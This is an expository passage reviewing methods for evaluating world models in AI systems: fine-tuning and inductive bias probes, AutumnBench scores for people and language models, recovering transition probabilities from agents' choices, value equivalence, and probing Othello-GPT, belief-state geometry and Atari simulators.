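Fine-tuning changes the network, so the test itself may cause a bad result. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, after repeating the orbital experiment. They kept the pre-trained transformer fixed and fitted a linear formula to its activations. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the formula's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned transformer.

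They also found that fine-tuning made a planet's speed and its distance from the star harder to read from the activations. They attribute this to the fine-tuning examples, which all came from our solar system, where the star always has the same mass. A network can fit such narrow data without keeping the information it would need for other stars.

That explanation is plausible for the force vectors, but it doesn't cover all the results. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned on the strength of the force, using thousands of systems with varied stars, and symbolic regression still didn't recover Newton's law. Internò and colleagues did not test R-IB or D-IB.

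The two experiments also measure different things. A linear formula with a correlation of 0.91 is good evidence that the network contains information about force. The inductive bias probe tests which rule the network learns from new examples. If ordinary fine-tuning erases the information about force, the network and the fine-tuning method together have no bias towards Newton's law, even though the network contained the necessary information before fine-tuning. An evaluator therefore has to specify the learning method along with the states. Someone who plans to fine-tune a model before deploying it has a good reason to use fine-tuning in the test.

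Fine-tuning can also make a poor model look good. Internò and colleagues tested networks on a supernova simulation, and none predicted the next state well. When they kept a network's weights fixed and used it to predict the total internal energy, the predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently by teaching the network the task.

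### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the transformer's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The network began training with no information about which bins were close together, and 20 billion tokens of data only partly corrected this. The best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from the network's code for its bin had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect fit. With coordinates this imprecise, the network cannot accurately calculate the distances that Newton's law requires.

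Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. Small errors then built up quickly when the network predicted many steps ahead, so the researchers added random noise to the positions it received during training, which taught it to correct such errors. With both at their best settings, this network predicted orbits more accurately than one that used bins.

It still didn't calculate forces precisely. When the network could see 100 past positions, a linear function of its activations predicted the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less accurately (about 0.9). The researchers call this a Keplerian world model, because Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity. When the network could see only two past positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

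The formula for the next position makes the second result less surprising. Over a short interval Δt, that position is approximately 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + aΔt², where a is the acceleration. A network that sees only the last two positions has to add the acceleration term, and in these simulations, where the star never changes, force is just acceleration multiplied by the planet's mass. The network that sees 100 positions can instead use the elliptical shape of the orbit, and it predicted more accurately over long stretches than the network that sees two.

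The experiment shows that small changes to a network can determine which variables it uses. It doesn't show whether either network would pass the inductive bias probe, because Liu and colleagues only read activations. Whether a network passes might well depend on which functions the probe admits. Around a fixed star, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and where it is on that ellipse, and vice versa. Kepler's variables and Newton's therefore describe the same states. But, as with r and 1/r², a network that generalised smoothly in Kepler's variables could fail a test whose functions were linear in Newton's.

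### Counting the examples a model needs

An evaluator can count how many examples a model needs to learn a true rule, instead of asking which rule it adopts. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) does this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games whose rules players have to discover. A mechanic is a rule about how part of the game changes, such as a tile rotating whatever lands on it. Each time the model sees a mechanic in operation counts as one exposure.

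The test gives the model a recording of a person playing a game that was not in its training data. At each step the model predicts the next screen, receives the real one and then updates its parameters. The researchers' scoring tool, MechEval, checks only the cells of the screen that a game mechanic changes. Scoring the whole screen would be a poor test, because a model that predicted no change would get 98.8 per cent of cells right.

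A mechanic counts as learned at the first exposure after which accuracy stays at 80 per cent or more until the end of the recording. If accuracy after zero to five exposures is 0, 50, 85, 70, 90 and 95 per cent, the model needed four exposures rather than two, because accuracy fell to 70 per cent after the third.

The researchers tested WARC, their own transformer with 35 million parameters. It learned 81 per cent of the mechanics, with a median of 74 exposures if each mechanic it never learned is counted as learned at its last exposure. Without updates during the game, it learned only 14 per cent. A version that updated during the game but had no training on other games learned 49 per cent, so training on other games gave the model a useful inductive bias.

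After ten to nineteen exposures to a mechanic, WARC predicted the effects of key presses in situations it had not seen with about 80 per cent accuracy, so it had done more than memorise screens. Its accuracy for clicks was about 70 per cent, and fell to about 40 per cent on the next level of the game. WARC also overgeneralised. After learning how an object moves, it often predicted that the object would pass through a wall. Counting exposures does not capture this mistake, because a blocked move is not an occurrence of the movement mechanic. A model can therefore meet the criterion without having learned when the rule applies.

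The researchers listed the games' mechanics in a codebook with 107 entries, based on the games' code and what happens on the screen. They then checked the codebook against the programs and had two people review it, which left 81 mechanics. They removed 12 that never occurred in the recordings, had no visible effect or occurred too rarely, leaving 69 in 20 games. They excluded another five games because they couldn't assign the changes on the screen to single objects.

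Researchers can test any model that predicts the next screen, because the list of mechanics does not depend on the model's internal concepts. But the exposure counts depend on how the researchers divide up the rules. If a player moves right 40 times and up 40 times, a single "the player moves" mechanic has 80 exposures, while separate mechanics for the two directions have 40 each. A model that learned both directions only at the end would appear to need about twice as many exposures under the first list as under the second.

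## Testing how the system acts in changed environments

An evaluator can also let a system explore an environment, change something, and watch how the system responds. Suppose a household robot spends a day exploring a kitchen, and its owner then moves the knives to another drawer. If the robot registers the change, it must have had some expectation about where the knives were, whatever variables it uses internally. This kind of test requires neither a list of rules the system should have learned nor written predictions from the system.

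*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a protocol called WorldTest. In the interaction phase, the system can explore for any length of time and reset the environment to its starting point, but it receives no reward. It is told what type of test will follow, but not the details. In the test phase, it pursues an explicit goal in an altered environment and is scored only on what it does there.

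The evaluator builds each test around an environment-level query, a question about the environment's rules as a whole. One such query is whether the robot could still reach the bathroom if someone shut the kitchen door. The answer depends on every route through the house, including routes the robot has never taken. Formally, a query is a function q that gives an answer for every possible environment M. The evaluator turns it into a test with a second function,

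τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H),

where ξ stands for randomly drawn details, such as which door to shut. M′ is the altered environment, R is the scoring rule and H is the number of steps. For the bathroom query, M′ is the house with the door shut, and R might give the robot a point for reaching the bathroom within H steps. The test is a good one if high scores under R go with correct answers to q. This isn't automatic, because a robot that wanders about at random might also end up in the bathroom.

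### Three tasks on a grid

The researchers used the protocol to build AutumnBench, a set of 43 small environments with three tasks each, or 129 tasks in all. Each environment is a grid of coloured cells, usually 16 by 16. Some resemble Atari games, and others simulate plants growing or someone building a sandcastle. Seventeen of the 43 environments involve chance. A player can press an arrow key, click on a cell or wait.

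In masked-frame prediction, the system steps through a recording from the environment. Part of the grid is hidden towards the end, and the system chooses which of six options shows the hidden part of the last frame.

In change detection, the system acts in a version of the environment where one rule changes partway through, and it must name the first frame that shows the change. It gets full credit for that frame or the one before, no credit for any earlier frame, and partial credit for a later one.

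In the planning task, the rules stay the same but the system can no longer reset. It has to bring part of the grid into a target pattern.

WorldTest scores are ontology-free, but they still depend on the queries and on the observables, which here are cell colours. For example, Warrier and colleagues define the moment of change as the first observation that would have been impossible under the old rules. If a lamp that flickers half the time starts to flicker 90 per cent of the time, any sequence of flickers was already possible under the old rules, so a system that had learned the lamp's probabilities exactly would get no credit for it.

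### How people and models scored

The researchers recruited 517 people and gave each of them five problems, so about 20 people attempted each problem. They also tested five frontier language models from 2025, which received the grid as text and had one attempt per problem. They later added Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives scores as percentages. The last row shows an agent that presses keys and clicks at random for up to 1,000 steps, and guesses among the six options.

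| System | Change detection | Masked frames | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8 | 44.2 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 22.2 | 27.9 | 32.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3 | 25.6 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6 | 25.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7 | 19.5 | 20.9 |
| Random agent | – | 16.7 | 39.9 |

People scored 90.2 per cent overall, against 39.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 27.5 per cent for o3, the best of the original five models. For the human score, the researchers took the 80th percentile of attempts at each problem, rather than the average, to exclude participants who made little effort. If five out of 20 people solve a pass-or-fail problem, humans get full marks. The gap between a typical participant and a model is therefore probably smaller than the gap between these scores.

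The random agent reached the target more often than any of the original five models, because the benchmark checks for the target pattern after every step and 1,000 steps give the agent many chances to reach it by luck. The models may have taken far fewer steps, so this doesn't show that they planned worse than chance. But it does make a planning score of 35 per cent weak evidence of a world model.

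Change detection has a similar problem. If t* is the true frame and a system names a later frame t, its score is 1.377/(1 − xe⁻ˣ) − 1.178, where x = t/t*. Naming a frame twice as late scores 0.71 and three times as late scores 0.44, but the score never falls below about 0.2, however late the named frame is. The random agent set off the rule change 80 per cent of the time on average. If it then always named the last frame, it would score at least 16 per cent without knowing anything about the environment. Three of the six models scored less than that, and the other three scored only slightly more.

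### Why the models fell short

Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models explore and how they revise their beliefs. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5 per cent of people's actions, but together they made up less than 7 per cent of any model's. Claude Sonnet 4 never reset in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat their previous actions with a small variation, as an experimenter would. On a scale where 1 means exact repetition, the overlap between actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models.

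People also triggered more of each environment's conditional rules, 92.5 per cent on average, compared with 69 to 83 per cent for the models. Each model tended to score higher in environments where it had triggered more of the rules.

Claude Sonnet 4's notes from one environment illustrate both problems. After pressing the arrow keys, it concluded that the left key moved a blue cell right and the other three moved it left. The recording in the test phase then showed the cell moving when nobody pressed anything. This environment involves chance and its contents move by themselves, so the model had probably mistaken random movement for the effect of the keys. Waiting a few steps would have exposed the mistake. When the recording contradicted its rules, the model kept adding patterns to its notes and never considered that the movement might be random.

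This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlations and a few examples. The researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that resets cause better learning. One could test this by giving models recordings of people's exploration and checking whether the models' scores rise.

### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, if an agent succeeds at many different goals, its choices reveal an accurate predictive model of the environment.

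They assume an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other. The world model they look for is the table of transition probabilities P_ss′(a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "clean the kitchen, then return to the charger", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best strategy succeeds 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

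Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens with a probability p of 0.3, which the evaluator wants to recover. The evaluator gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- ring a bell, then push the closed door on ten occasions and have it open at most k times;
- flash a light, then push the closed door on ten occasions and have it open more than k times.

The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so its best choice is the more likely outcome. Its first action shows which one it has chosen. The evaluator repeats the question with increasing values of k. The door has a 38 per cent chance of opening at most twice and a 65 per cent chance of opening at most three times, so a perfect agent flashes the light until k reaches 3 and then switches to the bell. The algorithm subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by the number of pushes, which gives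 an estimate of (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at k = 30 and the estimate is 0.295. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome completes the table.

A less competent agent may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5 and ten pushes, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.15 to 0.35. Richens and colleagues prove that in general the error satisfies

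|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P̂ is the estimate and P the true probability. The first action counts as one subgoal and each push as two, so 100 pushes have a depth n of 201. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is then at most 0.048. Halving it takes about four times as many pushes. The bound shrinks as n grows even if δ is large, so an agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if its failure rate holds for very long goals.

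The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If an event's probability is below about 0.7 per cent, it will probably not happen in 100 attempts, and the switching point is the same for all such probabilities. A robot could therefore do well on these goals while treating a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling down the stairs as zero.

The result also doesn't apply to agents that only pursue immediate outcomes. Suppose all the actions available in a state have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal for the next step, so an observer can't learn the effects even from an agent that always chooses optimally. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that nobody can extract a world model from short-term choices alone.

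Conant and Ashby made a similar claim in 1970 with their "good regulator" theorem, which is often summarised as the idea that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, the older theorem shows only that such a controller behaves deterministically. A thermostat that always did the same thing could meet that condition. With the new theorem, however, one can recover probabilities and use them to simulate the environment.

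### What the experiments recovered

The researchers tested a simplified algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The algorithm gives the system a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, instead of using totals. If an action works 70 per cent of the time, ten successes in a row are less likely than two failures but slightly more likely than three. A system with an accurate model would therefore switch to choosing the successes when the run of failures reaches three, which gives an estimate of about 0.72 for the action's success rate.

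They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Training steps | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 50 | Maximum depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 3,000 | 0.097 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The algorithm still recovered a fairly accurate model from the better-trained agents, so average competence seems to be enough in a small environment.

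The experiment provides less evidence about whether agents without an explicit world model have an implicit one. Each agent estimated transition probabilities from its training data and planned with them, so it contained a world model by design. The algorithm was given only the agent's choices, and the experiment tested whether it could recover that model from them. The agents trained for 500 steps had seen each combination of state and action about five times, and deeper goals hardly reduced the error for these agents. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own models.

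The theorem assumes that an agent is competent and concludes that its model is accurate, but someone testing an unfamiliar system doesn't know whether it is competent. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof also works if the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, even if that model is wrong. An evaluator may find this version more useful, because the algorithm then recovers what the agent believes, and an evaluator who knows the true probabilities can measure how far off those beliefs are.

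### States that somebody has already named

This method uses only the agent's behavior, so recoding the agent's internal variables doesn't change the result. But the evaluator has to write every goal in terms of states such as "the door is open", and the agent has to understand those goals. The recovered table uses the same vocabulary. For a robot with a camera, someone must first decide which images count as an open door.

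The states must also include everything that affects what happens next. Suppose an agent uses the drinks machine, and an evaluator who can't see the credit treats "ready for a coin" as a single state. There is then no fixed probability that a drink follows a 50p coin, because it depends on how much credit the machine holds. The algorithm would still return an estimate, but it wouldn't correspond to any transition probability. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible in a partly observed environment. This limitation is serious because most real environments are partly observed, and an agent's concepts are most likely to differ from ours when they concern hidden variables.

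Transition probabilities can also leave out knowledge that an agent needs when its environment changes. Suppose a boiler's warning light and its alarm always come on in the same step. The probabilities are the same whether the light triggers the alarm or the alarm triggers the light, so an agent can achieve every goal in the original house without knowing which is true. If someone removed the bulb, however, the agent would need to know this to predict whether the alarm would still sound. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. Adapting to new environments therefore requires more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

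### Counting only the errors that affect decisions

If the point of a world model is to support decisions, an evaluator might ignore errors that never change one. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this idea value equivalence. A value function v gives each state a number for how good it is to be there. Planning algorithms repeatedly calculate the value of following a policy π from a state s,

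Σₐ π(a|s) [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P_ss′(a) v(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward and γ is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. This calculation is the Bellman update. Two models are value-equivalent for a chosen set of policies and value functions if they always give the same result.

For example, a robot vacuum that crosses a hall may end up on the rug, on the mat or at the top of the stairs. One model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the rug and the mat are each worth 10 and the stairs are worth 0, both models give the crossing an expected value of 9. The models are therefore equivalent for deciding whether to cross, although if the first were true, the second would have a log score averaging 0.76 bits per prediction worse than the first.

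If the owner then decides that the rug is worth only 5, the expected values become 6.5 and 8.5. Adding policies or value functions can only make equivalence harder to achieve. The expected value of a function that is 1 on the rug and 0 elsewhere is the probability of the rug, so if the evaluator allows every function of this kind, only models with identical probabilities are equivalent. The evaluator has to say in advance what matters, but the resulting ranking doesn't depend on a model's internal vocabulary. The farmer got the same kind of ranking when he compared forecasts by how much hay he would lose by using them.

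Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, argue that researchers who build video models have neglected this lesson. These researchers often present their models as tools for controlling robots but test whether the videos look realistic. Yu and colleagues accept such tests for a model that only has to produce videos. For a model meant to guide a robot, they want tests of how well it predicts the task-relevant effects of particular actions from a particular starting point.

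Recordings show what follows the actions people happened to take. If the people in a set of kitchen videos open the oven only when dinner is ready, a model may learn that opening an oven reveals cooked food. It would predict the videos well, but it would wrongly predict cooked food for a robot that opened the oven after two minutes.

Another reason is that a planner tends to choose the plans its model overrates. Suppose a robot has 100 possible plans, each really worth 10 points, and its model is right about 99 of them but values the last at 60. The model's average error is only half a point, but a planner that picks the highest-valued plan will choose the overrated one every time. If that plan were actually harmful, the robot would still choose it, despite the model's low average error. This is a good argument for testing a model together with the planner that will use it.

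A model judged by the decisions it supports can be excellent for the chosen purposes and useless for others. If a cleaning robot's value functions depend only on dirt, a model of the house without the cat may be equivalent to one that includes it. The evaluator would discover the omission only after adding a value function for the cat's safety. Fixing the value functions in advance is reasonable for a machine with one job, but it works poorly for a general-purpose system, whose future tasks are unknown.

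### Separating the world model from the rest of the system

The main objection to behavioural tests is that acting well takes more than an accurate world model. The system also has to explore, plan, remember what it has seen and follow instructions, and a fault in any of these can lower its score.

AutumnBench provides strong evidence for the objection. Warrier and colleagues gave an agent the true program behind each environment, so its world model was perfect, but it still scored significantly lower than people on all three types of task. In planning, for instance, the agent searched no more than ten steps ahead, so it could miss any longer solution. In change detection, it compared simulations of the old and new rules, and two simulations that involve chance can differ even when the rules are the same. A poor score therefore doesn't prove that an agent's world model is bad.

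The wording of the prompt may also affect scores. On 24 of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged between 6 and 26 per cent depending on which of four prompts it received, though with so few problems some of the difference could be chance. Six models rank in almost the same order on this benchmark as on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix software (the rank correlation is 0.89). Warrier and colleagues take this as a sign that skill at modelling an environment carries over to programming. It could equally mean that both benchmarks measure general capability.

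The software around a model can also affect its score. In a video game test, for example, a program called a harness passes each screen to the model and carries out its moves. A model might win 60 per cent of the games with a basic harness and 95 per cent with one that also keeps notes on earlier screens and shows them to the model.

The model is the same, so if luck played no part, the gap of 35 points comes from the harness. It is less clear whether the harness improved the world model. The notes might help the system remember a game's rules, which would improve its predictions, or they might help it keep track of a plan. If a world model is whatever in a system lets it predict its environment, then a memory supplied by the harness is part of it, and the two scores belong to different systems. An evaluator who wants to compare models should give them all the same harness. Someone who plans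 to use this model with the note-keeping harness would learn more from the higher score.

Success that luck can't explain is easier to interpret than failure. Richens and colleagues note that their algorithm may underestimate what an agent knows, because an agent with a good model can still plan badly. But an agent that reliably achieves long and varied goals must have the relevant information somewhere.

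A more direct way to isolate the world model is to replace it while keeping everything else the same. Gao and colleagues did this in ALFWorld by giving the same agent predictions from an untrained model, a trained model and the real environment. This method works only if the world model is a separate component. When one network explores, predicts and chooses, an evaluator can at least remove differences in exploration by showing every system the same recording before the test, but separating the network's prediction from its planning requires looking at more than its behaviour.

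## Reading the world model from internal activations

A probe tests for information inside the network, so it can detect what the network has represented even when the network plans poorly. To build one for the drinks machine, an evaluator runs the network on many histories, records its activations after each, and labels each record with the credit in the machine. The evaluator then keeps the network fixed, fits a small predictor from activations to labels on, say, 80 per cent of the records, and tests the predictor on the rest.

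For labels such as "£1 of credit", the usual score is the error rate on the test records. For a number, such as the position of a ball, it is R², which is 1 minus the probe's total squared error divided by the total squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The score can be negative if the probe has fitted chance patterns in its training records.

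A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear probe, usually a small network, can combine them in more complicated ways. In Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model, the probe is the function g, which must be simple. How simple it must be can determine whether the network seems to have a world model.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random games of Othello. Players of Othello place discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The training data contained only lists of moves, with one token for each square, and no description of the board. The move the network predicted as most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. The error rate was 0.02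 per cent for another network, whose training data excluded all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves, so memorised games can't explain the result.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly and nonlinear ones did well, so the researchers concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

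Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels, which marked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the error rates, as percentages, at the network's best layer.

| Labels | Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
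|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | linear | 20.4 | 25.0 |
| Black, white, empty | nonlinear | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Mine, yours, empty | linear | – | 0.4 |

An evaluator who used only linear probes would therefore have found almost no trace of the colours when squares were labelled black or white, but a nearly perfect board in the other vocabulary. Since 47 per cent of squares are occupied, a probe that identified the occupied squares but assigned their colours at random would be wrong for half of them, or 23.5 per cent of all squares. The linear probes for black and white had an error rate close to this.

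The two vocabularies are related in the same way as "rainy" and "Minnesotan". A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t is positive. No weighted sum am + bt + c is positive in both black cases and negative in both white cases. The black cases require a + b + c and −a − b + c to be positive, and adding these shows that c must be positive. The white cases require a − b + c and −a + b + c to be negative, and adding these shows that c must be negative. A linear probe for black and white can therefore fail on a network that stores m and t, even though m and t together determine the colour.

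The result holds across several networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for "my piece" succeeds even on a single-layer Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board.

### Whether the network uses the board

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test for this, Li and colleagues changed the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, and then let the network finish its calculation. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the change to 0.12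 with it. On boards that no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network wasn't recalling positions from its training games.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a multiple of the linear probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. These experiments are convincing because the network had to produce the legal moves for a particular new board, which an arbitrary disturbance would be very unlikely to make it do.

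However, the board explains only part of how the network chooses moves. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the full board correctly. This became more common towards the end of the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network also has simpler rules for such positions. It still responds to changes in the board in these positions, with an average of 0.11 errors after an intervention. An evaluator who found an accurate board in the activations could therefore still be wrong about how the network chose a particular move.

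### The beliefs of an ideal predictor

Nanda and colleagues had to guess which labels the network might use. For some artificial environments, researchers can instead calculate what an ideal predictor would have to track. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used this calculation to choose their probe's target in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

They generated data with hidden Markov models. Such a process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An ideal predictor knows the rules of the process but sees only the tokens, so it can at best hold a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state. The earlier example of two biased coins works in much the same way, except that the hidden state never changes. If the person chose the coin by a fair draw, the probability of the coin that favours heads starts at 0.5, rises to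 0.9 after one head, and returns to 0.5 after a tail. In general, the belief η becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

after token x. Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process emits x and moves from one given state to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the new entries, so the division makes the probabilities sum to 1.

One of the processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief assigns a probability to each hidden state, and because the three probabilities sum to 1, each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that follow from all possible sequences of tokens form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next token, then looked for a linear formula that turned its 64 final activations into the correct point in the triangle.

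The formula reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or 0.0003 using the activations after a final rescaling step. That is a typical error of about 0.02 in a triangle whose coordinates run from 0 to 1. Fitting the formula to only 20 per cent of the inputs gave about the same error on held-out data. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs before fitting made the formula place every point at the centre of the triangle, so the original fit did not come merely from having 64 numbers to work with.

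A harder test used RRXOR, a process that emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, and then starts again. An ideal predictor moves among 36 beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of beliefs in the network's activations. These distances closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95) but not the distances between their next-token probabilities (0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later tokens, although it was trained to predict the next one.

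The linear formula recovered the RRXOR beliefs only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers, so an evaluator who looked only at the final layer would have missed them. A failed linear probe doesn't rule out the beliefs, because they may not be represented linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

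The target here uses no human labels, but the evaluator still has to know the process that generates the data. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data, and Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent beliefs about the states of a minimal one. They tested only processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For a board game or ordinary language, the belief would have more dimensions than the network has activations, so the network could store only a compressed version. Shai and colleagues also note that they found the beliefs but not the calculation that updates them. In a follow-up they cite, Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a memory.

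### Matching learned variables to the true ones

In simulations, researchers know the true latent variables and can compare all of them with the learned ones at once. The usual measure is the mean correlation coefficient. The evaluator calculates the correlation between every learned variable and every true one, ignoring its sign, and then pairs them off in the way that gives the highest average:

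MCC = max over pairings π of (1/d) Σᵢ |corr(ẑᵢ, z_π(i))|,

where d is the number of variables, ẑᵢ is a learned variable and z_π(i) is its true partner. If a model stores the cup's coordinates as −2y and 3x, the score is 1, because it ignores order, sign and scale. If the model stores the sum and difference of x and y instead, and x and y are independent and vary equally, each correlation is about 0.71 and so is the score.

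An evaluator can also predict each true variable from its partner with a linear formula and report the average R², which is 0.5 for the sum and difference. But a formula that uses both learned variables recovers x and y perfectly, with an R² of 1. The same model therefore gets 0.5, 0.71 or 1, depending on how much recoding the evaluator allows.

Identifiability theorems help an evaluator decide which differences between a model's latent variables and the true ones to ignore. Such a theorem gives conditions under which all models that fit the observations perfectly have the same latent variables, apart from certain harmless changes. The classic case is independent component analysis, where the observations are weighted sums of independent variables. If the matrix of weights is invertible and at most one variable is Gaussian, the observations determine the variables up to order and scale. The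 mean correlation coefficient is then a fair score, because a model that fits perfectly would get 1.

In the world that Klindt and colleagues studied, every latent variable has a bell-shaped distribution, so a low mean correlation coefficient could mean only that the learned variables are a rotation of the true ones. A formula that uses all the learned variables is a fairer test there. If the observations are arbitrary nonlinear mixtures of the latent variables, independence is not enough to identify those variables, whatever their distributions. Further assumptions can sometimes help, such as the sparse links between latent and observed variables that Zheng and colleagues require, but nobody can confirm such assumptions for a real kitchen from the camera images alone.

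A high score can also mislead if the true variables are correlated. Suppose the temperatures of two rooms have a correlation of 0.9, and a model stores the first room's temperature twice. Its mean correlation coefficient is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95, although all it has learned about the second room is what can be inferred from the first.

Evaluators also have to decide which true variables to include in the comparison. In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) include only the variables that directly affect the reward and the variables that influence those one step later. For a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for removing dirt, the list might include the dirt and the robot's position but not the colour of the walls. The standard therefore depends on the task, much as it does with value equivalence. Their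 method tries to recover the relevant variables as a group, so a score that pairs individual variables would require more than the method is designed to achieve.

### Probing simulators of Breakout and Pong

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied probes to IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks built as world models. IRIS converts each frame of a video game into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. The true positions and scores came from the memory of the simulated Atari console. The table gives the best R² for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to hit a wall of bricks.

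| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

In Pong, linear probes read the ball's position from both models with an R² of at least 0.95. This is more informative than their near-perfect results for the paddle and the score, which a linear probe can also read from the raw pixels. But the probe of raw pixels had a large negative R² for the ball, which means it did worse than guessing the average, probably because it had thousands of pixels to fit and only 10,000 frames in total. A more careful probe of the pixels would be a tougher baseline.

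In IRIS, the component that converts frames into tokens gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, and the transformer that makes the predictions raised it by only 0.02, so most of that accuracy came from perception. Predicting the next frame also requires the ball's direction and speed, which Zhang did not probe. A network could therefore score well on all four variables in the table without encoding the ball's motion.

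Results for DIAMOND also depend heavily on the type of probe. At one of its later layers, R² for the ball's horizontal position was −0.27 with a linear probe and 0.91 with a nonlinear one.

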